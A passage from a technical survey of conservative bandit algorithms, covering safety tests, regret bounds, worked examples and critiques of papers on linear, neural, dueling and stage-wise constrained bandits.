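Kazerouni and colleagues assume that the learner knows the baseline's reward in each round and that this reward is always at least some μ_min > 0. They also assume that the gap between the baseline's reward and the optimal reward lies between Δ_min and Δ_max, which can be set to the trivial bounds 0 and 1. μ_min must be positive because playing the baseline adds nothing to the budget in a context where its reward is zero.

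If λ is at least 1 and at least D², CLUCB satisfies the constraint in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, and its regret is at most

O(d · log(DT/(λδ)) · √T) + Δ_max · n₀

The first term is the regret of ordinary linear UCB. The second is the cost of conservatism, where n₀ is the number of fallback rounds, and it satisfies

n₀ ≤ 1 + 114d²(B√λ + σ)²/(αμ_min(Δ_min + αμ_min)) · [log(62d(B√λ + σ)/(√δ(Δ_min + αμ_min)))]²

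Neither the horizon T nor the number of actions appears in this limit, so there may be infinitely many actions.

As for separate arms, the proof starts from the last fallback. Let m be the number of exploratory plays before that round, plus one for the action that failed. Rearranging the failed test gives, for the fallbacks before it,

αμ_min · n₀ ≤ 8d(B√λ + σ) · √m · log(2m/δ) − (Δ_min + αμ_min) · m

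The positive term covers the losses of linear UCB and the learner's uncertainty about its total reward. It grows roughly as √m, while the negative term grows linearly in m. The right side therefore has a maximum, which limits the number of fallbacks for any horizon, as in Du and colleagues' later proof for GenCB.

For a fixed δ, the regret added by the safety constraint is constant in Conservative Linear UCB but grows with the horizon T in Conservative UCB. Kazerouni and colleagues present this as a clear improvement. However, if the user sets δ = 1/T, as is common, the added regret in Conservative Linear UCB also grows with T, through its squared logarithm. The dependence on α can also be worse: if the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δ_min is zero and the added regret grows with 1/(αμ_min)², compared with 1/(αμ₀) in the worst-case bound for Conservative UCB. Yang and colleagues later proved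 a lower bound for linear bandits, which shows how much of the added regret is unavoidable.

The formula's constants are far too large for it to predict how long a real run would stay conservative. For the two-feature example, with α = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the formula gives an upper bound of about nine million fallback rounds.

### When the learner does not know the baseline's rewards

If the baseline's rewards are unknown, the learner can still see which action the baseline would choose and what features that action has. Kazerouni and colleagues rearrange the constraint so that the fallback rounds appear on only one side:

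(reward from exploratory plays) + α · (reward from fallback rounds) ≥ (1 − α) · (what the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds)

Both sides of the inequality include the current round, with the proposed action on the left and the baseline's action on the right. The learner uses the lowest plausible values on the left and the highest plausible value on the right. It also needs μ_min as an input, which gives it a lower bound on the fallback rewards before it has much data. In this variant, the learner also updates the ellipsoid after fallback rounds, and it keeps only weights that were plausible in all earlier rounds too.

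The regret bound still consists of linear UCB's regret plus a constant, but the constant now grows with 1/(αμ_min)² even if the baseline is far from optimal. In the two-feature example, ignoring logarithms, the constant is about 11 times as large as when the rewards are known. For separate arms, by contrast, not knowing μ₀ hardly changed the bound.

Part of the difference arises because the test computes its three worst cases separately, even though only one set of weights can be true. The current page and the page with both features each include the video, so the video's weight cancels out in a direct comparison. The test loses this cancellation because it uses a low weight for the video when calculating the value of the new page and a high one when calculating the value of the baseline.

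### The 2017 simulations

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB with known baseline rewards on 100 actions with four features each. They drew the features and weights from normal distributions, kept only cases in which all expected rewards were positive, and made the tenth-best action the baseline. The noise had standard deviation 1, δ was 0.001, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds.

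CLUCB first played the baseline for a long time, though less so for larger α, and its regret per round then approached that of linear UCB. In the first 1,000 rounds, linear UCB broke the constraint in a significant share of rounds, especially when α was small, while CLUCB met it for every α tested. CLUCB's success is partly due to its design, since a learner that plays only the baseline can't break the constraint. The action set stayed the same throughout each run, so the experiment didn't test changing contexts.

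### A less cautious algorithm

Garcelon and colleagues argue in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* that CLUCB and Conservative UCB play the baseline far more often than the constraint requires. On one problem, they compared Conservative UCB with a version given the true budget, which had almost the same regret as unconstrained UCB. Most of Conservative UCB's extra regret on that problem therefore came from its pessimistic estimate of the budget rather than from the constraint itself.

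Their first change is to the test. CLUCB estimates the value of past plays from the ellipsoid, although the learner has already received rewards for them. Garcelon and colleagues instead add up those rewards and subtract a margin for luck:

ψ = σ√(2mL) + (2/3)L, with L = log(3m²/δ)

Given the past, the noise in each reward has mean zero, even though the learner chooses its actions adaptively. The summed noise is therefore a martingale, and standard inequalities limit how far it can stray from zero. The learner still uses the ellipsoid to value the proposed action, but never values it below zero. Du and colleagues' GenCB also sums received rewards, but it subtracts no margin because it constrains those rewards themselves.

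The new margin grows with √m, while CLUCB's deduction can grow with √(dm), so the change matters most when there are many features. In the two-feature example, it only reduces the deduction after 2,000 exploratory plays from 166 to 152. With 100 features and the settings of Garcelon and colleagues' linear experiment, the new margin is about 43, while CLUCB's deduction can be as high as about 190. The new test can be stricter early on. In the Zonlex example, it subtracts 2.7 clicks before any exploration, which raises the initial wait from 38 baseline plays to 64. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove the new test is always less strict.

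Their second change is to the choice of action. When the top action fails the test, CLUCB falls back on the baseline even if another action would pass. Suppose Zonlex has a budget of 0.12 and three candidate pages:

| Page | Lower bound | Upper bound | Budget needed in the worst case | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.35 | No |
| B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.10 | Yes |
| C | 0.52 | 0.56 | None | Yes |

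CLUCB first selects A, which fails the safety check, so it shows the current page. The fallback that Wu and colleagues recommend would show C, which is better than the current page but gives the learner little information. Garcelon and colleagues' method shows B, the page with the highest upper bound among those that pass the check. It shows the current page only if no page that passes has an upper bound above the current page's reward.

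A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper asked about this rule in 2016. Wu and colleagues objected that it might not build up enough budget, which Garcelon and colleagues resolve with their proof. Any page the learner chooses has an upper bound at least as high as the baseline's reward, so it can fall short of the baseline by at most twice its margin. These shortfalls add up to roughly √m, while the tolerated loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The top action therefore still fails the test in at most a constant number of rounds.

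Like CLUCB's, the regret bound is linear UCB's regret plus a constant, here of order Δ_max · d²/(αμ_min)² up to logarithms. Garcelon and colleagues reduce the factor in the limit on fallbacks from 114 to 48, but their bound doesn't shrink when the baseline has a large gap. For a gap of 0.2 in the Zonlex example, CLUCB's bound is about half as large as theirs, ignoring logarithms, so the evidence for the new algorithm comes from experiments.

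### How much the changes gain

For separate arms, Garcelon and colleagues generated 70 problems with ten arms each. They drew the means between 0.25 and 0.75, used the fourth-best arm as the baseline and set α to 0.05. They reported results for the problem where their algorithm had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB. Even there, the new test alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice of action alone by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Choosing the highest upper bound was much more effective than choosing the highest lower bound, as Wu and colleagues had recommended.

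The linear experiment used 30 actions with 100 features and the sixth-best action as the baseline. On the least favourable of 70 problems, the learner's regret was 38% lower than CLUCB's. Almost all of this reduction came from the new choice of action, although the new test also helped on average over the problems. In another test, with the third-best action as the baseline, the learner played actions that were neither the top proposal nor the baseline in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have played the baseline in those rounds.

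For a test closer to practice, Garcelon and colleagues used the Jester dataset of joke ratings. They took 40 jokes and the 19,181 users who had rated all of them, and described each joke with 35 features. The algorithm had to learn the tastes of a randomly selected new user, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. Over 100,000 rounds, their algorithm's regret was less than half of CLUCB's. However, the simulation generated each reward from the fitted linear model plus noise, so the linear assumption held by construction. Each run also involved a single user, so the context didn't change either.

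### Checking the constraint only at checkpoints

Garcelon and colleagues also adapt their algorithm to a manager who checks the total only every N rounds. Before each action, the learner checks whether it could still meet the constraint at the next checkpoint by playing the baseline until then. This lets it use in advance the budget that those baseline plays would add, at least αμ_min each. If Zonlex's manager checks after every 1,000 visitors, the learner can start exploring immediately and could still meet the constraint after 100 visitors in a row who never click.

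If the checkpoints are far enough apart, the extra term in the regret bound disappears. In simulations with separate arms over 20,000 rounds, the additional regret compared with UCB fell as the checkpoints became rarer. Some additional regret remained even with a single check at the end, because the learner still rejected actions based on pessimistic estimates. To use the relaxed rule, the learner must know either the minimum time between checks or the distribution of times between them. If the manager can check at any moment, the learner must satisfy the original constraint.

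### When only the distribution of contexts is known

Sometimes the learner must act before it sees the context. For example, a farmer chooses seed using a weather forecast, but the yield depends on the actual weather. *Stochastic Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2022) adapts CLUCB to this case by replacing each action's feature vector with its average over the forecast distribution, leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

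Not knowing the context adds a regret term that grows with the square root of the number of exploratory plays. Lin and colleagues claim that this term is constant, but their proof relies on a lemma that states that a negative quantity is at least as large as a positive one. The error doesn't change the order of the total regret, because linear UCB's regret already grows with √T. The safety guarantee has a more serious gap. The test is based on the value of exploratory plays in average weather, but the constraint applies to the weather that occurs, so a run of bad seasons could violate the constraint even if the learner knew the weights exactly.

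Lin and colleagues tested the method on a model fitted to 2,158 maize yields from 24 varieties at 22 locations. Over 1,000 rounds, linear UCB with known contexts and no constraint had the lowest regret, followed by CLUCB with known contexts. The version given only the context distribution had the highest regret.

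## Contextual bandits with nonlinear rewards or preference feedback

CLUCB, the algorithm from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, requires numerical rewards that are linear in known features. If clicks depend on the features through a neural network, the set of plausible weights is hard to determine, so the learner has no ellipsoid of weights to use in its safety test. Two papers by the same three researchers develop safety tests for nonlinear rewards and for preferences between pairs of options.

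### Certifying safety from past prediction errors

In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) propose C-SquareCB, which uses an online regression oracle. This is any prediction algorithm that estimates the value of each action before a play and updates itself with the observed result. The researchers chose this over keeping CLUCB and putting confidence bounds around a neural network's predictions, because the regret bound of NeuralUCB, which uses such confidence bounds, can grow in proportion to T. Their analysis depends only on a limit on the oracle's errors.

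Deb and colleagues work with costs between 0 and 1, so the floor on rewards becomes a ceiling on costs. The learner's total expected cost must never exceed (1 + α) times the baseline's. If a visitor who doesn't click costs 1, Zonlex's current page costs 0.50 per visitor and the ceiling is 0.55, which is the same as a floor of 0.45 clicks. The cost version is much stricter when the baseline is good. For a baseline page with a click rate of 0.9, the ceiling is 0.11, which requires a click rate of at least 0.89, whereas the constraint on rewards would allow 0.81.

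After m predictions, the oracle's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in some class, such as all networks of a given shape, by at most ρ(m). Deb and colleagues assume that the true cost function belongs to this class. Clicks are random, so even predicting the true click rates leaves some squared error, and the oracle can do better than that only by luck. A small excess error therefore means that the predictions are close to the true expected costs. With high probability, the squared differences between them, averaged over the actions the learner might have drawn, add up to at most 2ρ(m) + 16 log(8/δ).

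The safety test needs a limit on the total error rather than the total squared error. If m errors have squares that add up to S, the errors themselves add up to at most √(mS). Deb and colleagues add an allowance for luck in drawing actions, and the learner may explore if

(predicted cost of the proposed action) + (predicted costs of past exploratory plays) + (known baseline costs in fallback rounds) + 16√(m · (ρ(m) + log(4/δ))) ≤ (1 + α) · (baseline's cost over all rounds)

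As with CLUCB, the tolerated loss eventually outgrows the margin, but this can take many visitors. If ρ(m) + log(4/δ) is 10, the margin after 1,000 exploratory plays is 1,600 clicks. Zonlex tolerates a loss of 0.05 clicks per visitor, so if the new pages do only as well as the current one, the tolerated loss takes 32,000 visitors to reach that margin.

Deb and colleagues considered using the observed costs of past plays instead of predictions. They argue that they could not then prove a limit on the number of fallbacks, although Garcelon and colleagues had proved one for a similar test with linear rewards.

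The safety proof has two gaps. First, the margin as printed is zero before the first exploratory play, because m is 0. An untrained oracle that predicts a cost of 0.5 for every page would pass Zonlex's test in round 1, even if nobody would click on the proposed page. Counting the proposed play in m would fix this. Second, the learner draws an action before testing it, so when the test rejects some draws, the remaining ones no longer follow the probabilities that the proof averages over.

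### Inverse gap weighting

Without upper confidence bounds, the learner can't choose actions optimistically. C-SquareCB instead draws actions at random by inverse gap weighting, which gives an action a lower probability the worse its prediction is. Let z be the action with the lowest predicted cost ŷ(z). Each of the other K − 1 actions has probability

p(a) = 1 / (K + γ · [ŷ(a) − ŷ(z)])

and z gets the rest. The parameter γ controls how strongly the learner favours good predictions. With four pages, the probabilities are:

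| Predicted click rate | Probability at γ = 20 | Probability at γ = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.592 | 0.894 |
| 0.55 | 0.200 | 0.071 |
| 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.012 |

Whatever the true costs are, the expected loss in a round compared with the best action is at most

2K/γ + (γ/4) · (expected squared prediction error)

The loss can therefore be large only if γ is small or the oracle makes large errors, and the oracle's guarantee limits their total. C-SquareCB raises γ in proportion to the square root of the number of exploratory plays, which excludes fallback rounds because the oracle learns nothing from them.

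With high probability, the regret is at most of order

√(K · T · (ρ(T) + log(8/δ))) + K · (ρ(T) + log(8/δ)) / (αy_min(Δ_min + αy_min))

where y_min is the lowest expected cost of the baseline in any round and Δ_min is its smallest gap to the optimum. The second term is the cost of conservatism. It has the same form as CLUCB's, and the proof again looks at the last fallback, but the term now depends on the number of actions and on the oracle's error. For a sufficiently wide neural network trained by gradient descent, Deb and colleagues show that ρ(T) grows like log T, so the cost of conservatism does too.

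A second algorithm, C-FastCB, uses logarithmic loss and explores less when the lowest predicted cost is close to zero. Suppose there are four actions, γ is 40, the best action has a predicted cost of 0.01 and another has 0.21. C-SquareCB would draw the other action with probability 0.083 and C-FastCB with probability 0.0012. In C-FastCB's regret bound, the optimal policy's total cost L⋆ replaces T in the main term, up to a logarithm, which is a large improvement if the optimal policy rarely fails. But in the theorem, γ depends on the optimal policy's costs so far, which the learner doesn't know, so Deb and colleagues tuned γ by hand in their experiments.

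### Neural-network experiments

The experiments turn six public classification datasets into bandit problems. The learner sees an input and picks a class, with a loss of 0.01 if the class is correct and 1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer doesn't reveal the correct class. The baseline always picks the same class. C-SquareCB and C-FastCB used a two-layer network of width 100, updated every ten rounds. Over 5,000 rounds, averaged over ten runs, both had lower regret than CLUCB on every dataset, and C-FastCB did better than C-SquareCB on some of them. In a separate comparison on four datasets, Deb and colleagues report that both algorithms satisfied the constraint, while the same methods without a safety test violated it in some rounds.

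The regret results support using nonlinear models, but the safety results are weaker evidence because the baseline is so poor. With ten equally common classes, always choosing the same one has an average cost of about 0.90 per round, and the constraint with α = 0.1 allows 0.99. Random guessing also averages 0.90, which is within that limit. The experiments don't show how the algorithms would perform with a competent baseline, for which the cost version of the constraint is much tighter.

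### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two search results or two generated answers than to rate either one on a scale. In a dueling bandit, the learner therefore displays two items in each round and observes only which one the user prefers. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026), in *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, add a baseline to this problem. They use the Bradley–Terry model, in which each item x has an unknown utility f(x) and beats item y with probability

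σ(f(x) − f(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An item with utility 2 beats one with utility 1 in 73% of comparisons, and an item with utility 102 beats one with utility 101 equally often. Adding the same number to every utility doesn't change the probabilities, so comparisons can reveal differences in utility but never its absolute level. Comparing an item with itself gives no information, because each outcome has probability 1/2 whatever its utility.

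CLUCB's test depends on the absolute level of reward, because it adds up the lowest plausible rewards of past plays. Deb and colleagues construct a problem in which comparisons can never reveal this level. Each item has one feature that always equals 1, with a true weight of 0.5, and another that varies between 0 and 1. For α = 0.1, the varying feature has a weight of 0.225. Subtracting one item's features from another's cancels the constant feature, so comparisons provide no information about its weight, and zero always remains plausible. At that weight, any pair has an average utility of at most 0.225, but the constraint requires at least 0.45 per round. The test therefore forces the learner to fall back on the baseline in at least 45% of rounds, and regret grows in proportion to T. These fallbacks are unnecessary, because the baseline is always the worse of the two available items and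 every possible pair is safe.

The learner in this example knows the baseline's exact utilities, but CLUCB's test doesn't use them to narrow down the weights. Deb and colleagues point out that a modified test could value each item by its difference from the baseline, which would cancel the constant feature. Their result therefore shows only that the unmodified test fails.

### A constraint that depends only on differences

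Deb and colleagues avoid absolute utilities by giving each item a score, its probability of beating the best item available in that round, x⋆:

s(x) = σ(f(x) − f(x⋆))

The best item has a score of 0.5, and all other scores lie between 0 and 0.5. If x and y are the displayed items and b is the baseline's item, the conservative constraint becomes

Σ max{s(xᵢ), s(yᵢ)} ≥ (1 − α) · Σ s(bᵢ)  for every t

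where the sums run over rounds 1 to t. Only the better displayed item counts, so any pair that includes the baseline's item is at least as good as the baseline for the purposes of the constraint.

### MaxInP-BC, step by step

The algorithm for linear utilities, MaxInP-BC, adds a safety test to an existing method called MaxInP, short for "maximum informative pair". It estimates the weights by logistic regression and builds an ellipsoid from the differences between the items it has displayed. In each round, it then does the following:

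1. It discards every item that the data show to be worse than some other item. The rest are the promising items.
2. It proposes the two promising items whose difference in utility is the most uncertain. Let w be the width √(zᵀV⁻¹z), where z is the difference between their feature vectors and V is the matrix that defines the ellipsoid.
3. It computes c = min(B, 2βw), where β is the ellipsoid's radius and B is the largest possible difference in utility.
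4. It adds 1/2 − c/4 − (1 − α)s(b) to its lower bound on the budget. If the result is at least zero, it displays the proposed pair and keeps the new value.
5. Otherwise it displays the baseline's item with the promising partner whose difference from it is the most uncertain, and adds αs(b) to the lower bound instead.

If the ellipsoid contains the true weights, the best item is promising, so its difference from any other promising item is at most as uncertain as the proposed pair's. No promising item is therefore more than c below the best one, and the better item in the pair scores at least σ(−c). The slope of σ is never more than 1/4, so σ(−c) is at least 1/2 − c/4, the value the test uses. The learner knows without data that the best item's score is 1/2, and this known score replaces the absolute reward level in CLUCB.

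Suppose that the baseline's item is always 1 below the best item in utility. Its score is then σ(−1) = 0.269. With α = 0.1, the constraint requires 0.242 per round, and each fallback adds 0.027 to the budget. The proposed pair has the following effect:

| c | Score the learner can guarantee | Change in budget | Fallbacks needed from an empty budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 0.000 | −0.242 | 9 |
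| 1.50 | 0.125 | −0.117 | 5 |
| 1.03 | 0.242 | about 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.375 | +0.133 | 0 |

The pair passes without any saved budget once c is at most about 1.03. Testing σ(−c) directly would raise this threshold to 1.14. The approximation is worse for large c, because 1/2 − c/4 is negative when c is above 2, although scores cannot be negative. If B is 4, the learner therefore needs 28 fallbacks before its first exploratory pair, compared with nine if it tested σ(−c) directly.

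Even reaching 1.03 at the theoretical value of β would take about 4,000 comparisons of the same two items, assuming two features, feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05. The radius is so large partly because it contains a factor of 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of σ over the possible range of utility differences. If two items are far apart in utility, the better one nearly always wins, so another win gives little information about the exact difference. The factor 1/κ is about 9.5 for B = 2 and 57 for B = 4.

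MaxInP-BC differs from earlier conservative algorithms mainly in its choice of partner in step 5. Showing the baseline's item twice would be safe, but the learner would learn nothing in exactly the rounds when it is too uncertain to explore. MaxInP-BC instead compares the baseline's item with a different item, and this fallback comparison has at least half the width of the pair it replaces. If the difference between the two proposed items is uncertain, then the difference between the baseline's item and at least one of them must also be uncertain, and that item is available as a partner.

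A learner that doesn't know the baseline's exact score can assume the highest possible value, 1/2, in the test and the lowest possible value when it credits a fallback. Deb and colleagues prove the same regret bound for this version, but the test is harder to pass in practice. In the example, a pair would pass without saved budget only if c were at most 0.2 instead of 1.03, which takes about 27 times as many comparisons.

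### Regret bounds for linear and general utilities

Regret in this problem is the difference between the best item's utility and the average utility of the two displayed items, summed over rounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, MaxInP-BC satisfies the constraint in every round, and its regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

d√T/κ + Δ_max · d²/(κ²α²s_min²)

where Δ_max is the baseline's largest gap to the best item and s_min = σ(−Δ_max) is its lowest score. The paper's abstract gives the first term as d√(T/κ), which would be smaller, but the theorem and its proof give d√T/κ. The second term is the cost of conservatism and doesn't grow with T for a fixed δ.

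This term increases as the baseline gets worse, even though a worse baseline is easier to match. At α = 0.1, the factor 1/(α²s_min²) is about 1,400 for a gap of 1 and 44,000 for a gap of 3. This is partly because the proof counts only α/2, or 0.05, for each exploratory pair before subtracting c/4, while the true figure in the example is 0.258.

For nonlinear utilities, Deb and colleagues propose BTIGW-BC, which combines inverse gap weighting with an oracle that predicts comparisons. Unlike C-SquareCB, it decides whether to fall back to the baseline before it draws any items. When it explores, it draws both items of the pair independently, and when it falls back, it draws only the item to compare with the baseline.

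C-SquareCB's safety test doesn't transfer to preference feedback, because an oracle can predict every observed comparison correctly and still overestimate the scores. Suppose two displayed items have equal utility and the oracle predicts this. It may still assign both a score of 0.40 when their true score is 0.25, because it underestimates how far they are below the best item. More comparisons of this pair would not expose the error.

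BTIGW-BC therefore relies on a limit G(t) on its total regret, which holds because of how it samples. An exploratory round earns a credit of 1/2 − (1 − α)s(b) and a fallback earns αs(b). The learner explores only if its total credit, including the credit for the current round, is at least G(t)/4. Its regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√(K · T · A(T)) + Δ_max · K · A(T)/(α²s_min²), with A(T) = ρ_log(T)/κ + 1/κ²

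where ρ_log is the oracle's excess logistic loss. If the class contains finitely many utility functions, there is an oracle for which A(T) is constant, and then the cost of conservatism doesn't grow with T either.

### Simulations with synthetic preferences

Deb and colleagues ran each algorithm for 10,000 rounds on 50 random problems. They measured safety as the ratio of the learner's total score to the baseline's, which must stay at or above 1 − α.

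The linear test used 50 items with ten features each, 14% of which were better than the baseline's, and set α to 0.05. Plain MaxInP's average ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below the required 0.95 for roughly the first 100 rounds. MaxInP-BC's average never fell below 0.991, and its regret was 1.39 times MaxInP's. Always playing the baseline produced 3.5 times as much regret as MaxInP-BC.

The test with general utilities had 40 items, 64 possible quadratic utility functions and α = 0.02. BT-IGW, the algorithm without a safety test, had a regret of 464.5, but its average ratio started at 0.862 and stayed below 0.98 for about 190 rounds. BTIGW-BC's average ratio never fell below 1.014. Its regret was about 1,250, which is 2.69 times BT-IGW's, while always playing the baseline had a regret of about 3,090. When Deb and colleagues relaxed α to 0.05 or more, or reduced the number of items to ten,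 BTIGW-BC matched or beat BT-IGW.

These results don't test the theorems, because Deb and colleagues tuned the width of the confidence bounds on separate problems. MaxInP-BC used 5% of the theoretical β, which reduces the 4,000 comparisons in the example to about ten. This is reasonable given how loose the theory is, but the probability guarantee no longer applies. The reported violations also refer to the average ratio over 50 runs, so individual runs could have fallen below the floor despite "zero violation".

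### The other displayed item

The constraint applies only to the better of the two answers, although users usually read both. In the example with a gap of 1, the baseline's item satisfies the constraint even if its partner is 2 below the best item and scores only 0.119. The pair's average score is then 0.194, below the floor of 0.242, so a constraint on the average would forbid this fallback. The rule that makes fallbacks informative therefore also permits poor partners. Early in a run, c may still equal B, and then the partner can be the worst item available.

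This way of counting also inflates the safety ratios. A fallback pair never scores less than the baseline, and it scores more whenever the partner is better. BTIGW-BC can therefore have a ratio above 1 before it has learned anything, even if many of the partners are poor. The regret bound includes both items, so poor partners must become rare over a long run, but the bound doesn't protect the users who see them at the start.

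Deb and colleagues suggest a stricter version for future work, in which every displayed pair, rather than the running total, must meet the floor. Earlier gains could then no longer offset a bad pair, but a good item could still offset a poor one shown with it. *Contextual Conservative Interleaving Bandits* (Takemura, 2023) also considers a learner that chooses several actions at once, and requires that the actions chosen in each round be not much worse than given baseline actions. That problem uses rewards, however, so its solution doesn't carry over directly to a learner that sees only preferences.

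## Linear bandits with continuous action sets: a baseline that binds in every round

If rewards are numerical and linear in the action's features, several algorithms already meet a floor that binds in every round. The per-round constraint is

⟨θ⋆, xₜ⟩ ≥ (1 − α)μ₀ for every t

where xₜ is the feature vector of the action in round t, θ⋆ is the vector of unknown weights, and the baseline's reward μ₀ may change from round to round. Since earlier gains no longer count, only new knowledge about the actions gives the learner more freedom.

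With separate arms, the learner learns nothing about the other arms by playing the baseline, so its first play of any other arm may violate the constraint, as Pacchiano and colleagues point out. The algorithms below therefore need a continuous action set, so that the learner can move away from the baseline in small steps, and a linear model, which limits how much a small step can change the reward.

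### Mixing a candidate with the baseline action

A set of actions is convex if it contains every point on the line between any two of its members. Suppose a clinic gives each patient 30 mg of drug A, with an expected benefit of 0.5 on a scale that ends at 1. With α = 0.2, the floor is 0.4. The clinic wants to try 30 mg of drug B instead, but it knows from its data only that the expected benefit is at least 0.2, so the full dose might fall below the floor. If the set of treatments is convex, the clinic can give 20 mg of A with 10 mg of B. If the benefit is also linear in the doses, the expected benefit of this mixture is at least (2/3) × 0.5 + (1/3) × 0.2 = 0.4, which meets the floor exactly.

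In general, if the candidate's lower bound ℓ is below the floor, its share of the mixture can be at most

p = αμ₀/(μ₀ − ℓ)

which is 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 here. If the lower bound rises to 0.3, the share rises to one half, and at 0.4 the clinic can use the candidate undiluted.

Every patient receives the same mixture. Giving the full dose of drug B to a random third of patients would guarantee the same average benefit, but those patients would be guaranteed a benefit of only 0.2. The calculation depends on the linear model, so it fails if the two drugs interact.

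Dilution slows learning. Under the conservative constraint, two rounds of baseline play would save a budget of 0.2, enough for one undiluted trial of drug B in the third round. That trial would use as much of drug B as three diluted trials. But a one-third dose changes the expected benefit by only a third as much, while the noise stays the same, so it takes nine diluted trials to match the precision of one undiluted trial. With dilution, the clinic therefore learns about drug B at a third of the speed. For any share p, the slowdown is 1/p, and it is worst at the start, when the lower bounds are lowest.

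### SCLTS and SCLUCB

Khezeli and Bitar introduced this constraint in 2019, along with SEGE, a greedy algorithm that mixes the baseline action with random exploration. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, use the same mixture, but only while the learner has too little data to do better. They build on CLUCB's ellipsoid of plausible weights, with estimate θ̂, data matrix V and radius β. As before, B is the largest possible length of the weight vector, and D is the largest possible length of an action's feature vector.

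Their main algorithm, stage-wise conservative linear Thompson sampling (SCLTS), does the following in each round:

1. It forms the estimated safe set, which contains every action x whose lower bound ⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β√(xᵀV⁻¹x) is at least (1 − α)μ₀.
2. It adds random noise to θ̂, with more noise in directions where it has few data, and finds the action in the safe set with the highest reward under these perturbed weights.
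3. It plays this action if the smallest eigenvalue of V is large enough. This eigenvalue measures how much data the learner has in the direction it knows least about.
4. If the eigenvalue is too small or the safe set is empty, it plays a perturbed baseline action, (1 − ρ)x₀ + ρζ, where x₀ is the baseline action and ζ is a random vector of length 1.

Step 2 is Thompson sampling, which explores by randomly perturbing the weights. SCLUCB, the UCB version, is the same except that it plays the action in the safe set with the highest upper confidence bound.

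The plain baseline would also be safe in step 4, but it would only repeat what the learner already knows. The perturbation adds information in every direction. Its share is

ρ = αμ_min/(B + μ_max)

where μ_min and μ_max are the lowest and highest rewards of the baseline over all rounds. This is the mixing formula for a candidate about which the learner has no data, because a random direction can earn as little as −B. For the clinic, with B = 1, ρ is 0.1/1.5 = 1/15. The proof assumes that the action set contains every vector of length up to 1. A set of drug doses doesn't satisfy this, because doses can't be negative, although a small change to a positive baseline dose may still be a valid treatment.

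The threshold in step 3 is

(2Dβ/(Δ_min + αμ₀))²

where Δ_min is the baseline's smallest gap to the optimum. It ensures that the best action is in the estimated safe set. The best action earns at least as much as the baseline, so it exceeds the floor by at least Δ_min + αμ₀. Its estimated reward may be too low by one confidence margin, and the test subtracts another. Once the learner has enough data in every direction for two margins to fit into that space, the best action passes. From then on, the constraint no longer excludes the action the learner is looking for.

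With high probability, SCLUCB's regret is of order d√T · log T. SCLTS's bound is of order d^(3/2) · √T · (log T)^(3/2), up to a factor that depends only on d. Both bounds match the usual ones for the unconstrained methods. Moradipari and colleagues mostly use Thompson sampling, despite its weaker bound, because it maximises a linear function over the safe set, whereas UCB must optimise over actions and weights together.

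The number of fallbacks grows only logarithmically with T, compared with √T in the earlier bound for SEGE. The main part of the limit is

(2Dβ_T/(ρσ_ζ(Δ_min + αμ_min)))²

where β_T is the ellipsoid's radius at the end of the run and σ_ζ² is the variance of ζ in the direction where it varies least. Because ρ is proportional to α, halving α roughly quadruples this term if the baseline is far from optimal. If the baseline may be optimal, so that Δ_min is zero, halving α makes the term 16 times as large. If the learner doesn't know the baseline's reward, it compares the candidate's lowest plausible reward with the baseline's highest. This multiplies the term by (2 − α)², or 3.24 at α = 0.2.

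Moradipari and colleagues tested the algorithms on problems with two features, averaging over 100 runs. At α = 0.2, SEGE's regret grew faster at the start and varied widely between problems, while the regret of SCLTS and SCLUCB varied little. A larger α gave SCLTS lower regret over 10,000 rounds. One experiment used the clinic's numbers, with a baseline reward of 0.5 and a floor of 0.4. The expected reward of SCLTS started at about 0.475, later rose, and stayed above the floor throughout the 3,000 rounds shown.

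That last result doesn't fit the published rule. With the experiment's weights, the best action earns 0.64, which is 0.24 above the floor. The radius β is at least 1 even without noise, so the smallest eigenvalue would have to reach about 69. It starts at 1, and each fallback adds an average of about 1/450 in the direction with the least data. The learner would therefore need about 31,000 fallbacks before its first Thompson-sampling action. The simulation seems to have used a less demanding test or a larger perturbation, so it is evidence for the general approach but not for the algorithm in the theorem.

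### A separate limit on cost

A limit on side effects may exclude the action with the highest reward, which a floor on reward never does. Moradipari and colleagues extend SCLTS to a floor on a second measured quantity, but they assume that the action with the highest reward does at least as well as the baseline on that quantity. In the clinic, this means the most effective treatment must cause no more side effects than the present one. Without this assumption, the learner must look for the best safe action, which may lie exactly on the safety limit.

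Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, show why this matters. Their constraint is

⟨θ⋆, Mx⟩ ≤ τ

with a known matrix M and a known threshold τ. The same unknown weights determine both the reward and the cost, and the learner observes only the reward. Amani and colleagues have systems such as power grids in mind, where an operator manages customers' demand to reduce costs but must not violate the grid's operating limits.

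The algorithm, Safe-LUCB, has two phases. It first plays random actions from a small region around zero, where the constraint holds for any weights of length up to B. It then uses the ellipsoid to build an estimated safe set and plays the action in that set with the highest optimistic reward estimate. The first phase has to be long enough for the estimated safe set to come close to the true one. In one simulation without this phase, regret grew at a much worse rate.

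The required length of the phase depends on the slack, the difference between τ and the cost of the best safe action. If the slack is positive and the learner knows it, a phase of length proportional to log(T)/slack² brings the best action into the estimated safe set, and total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

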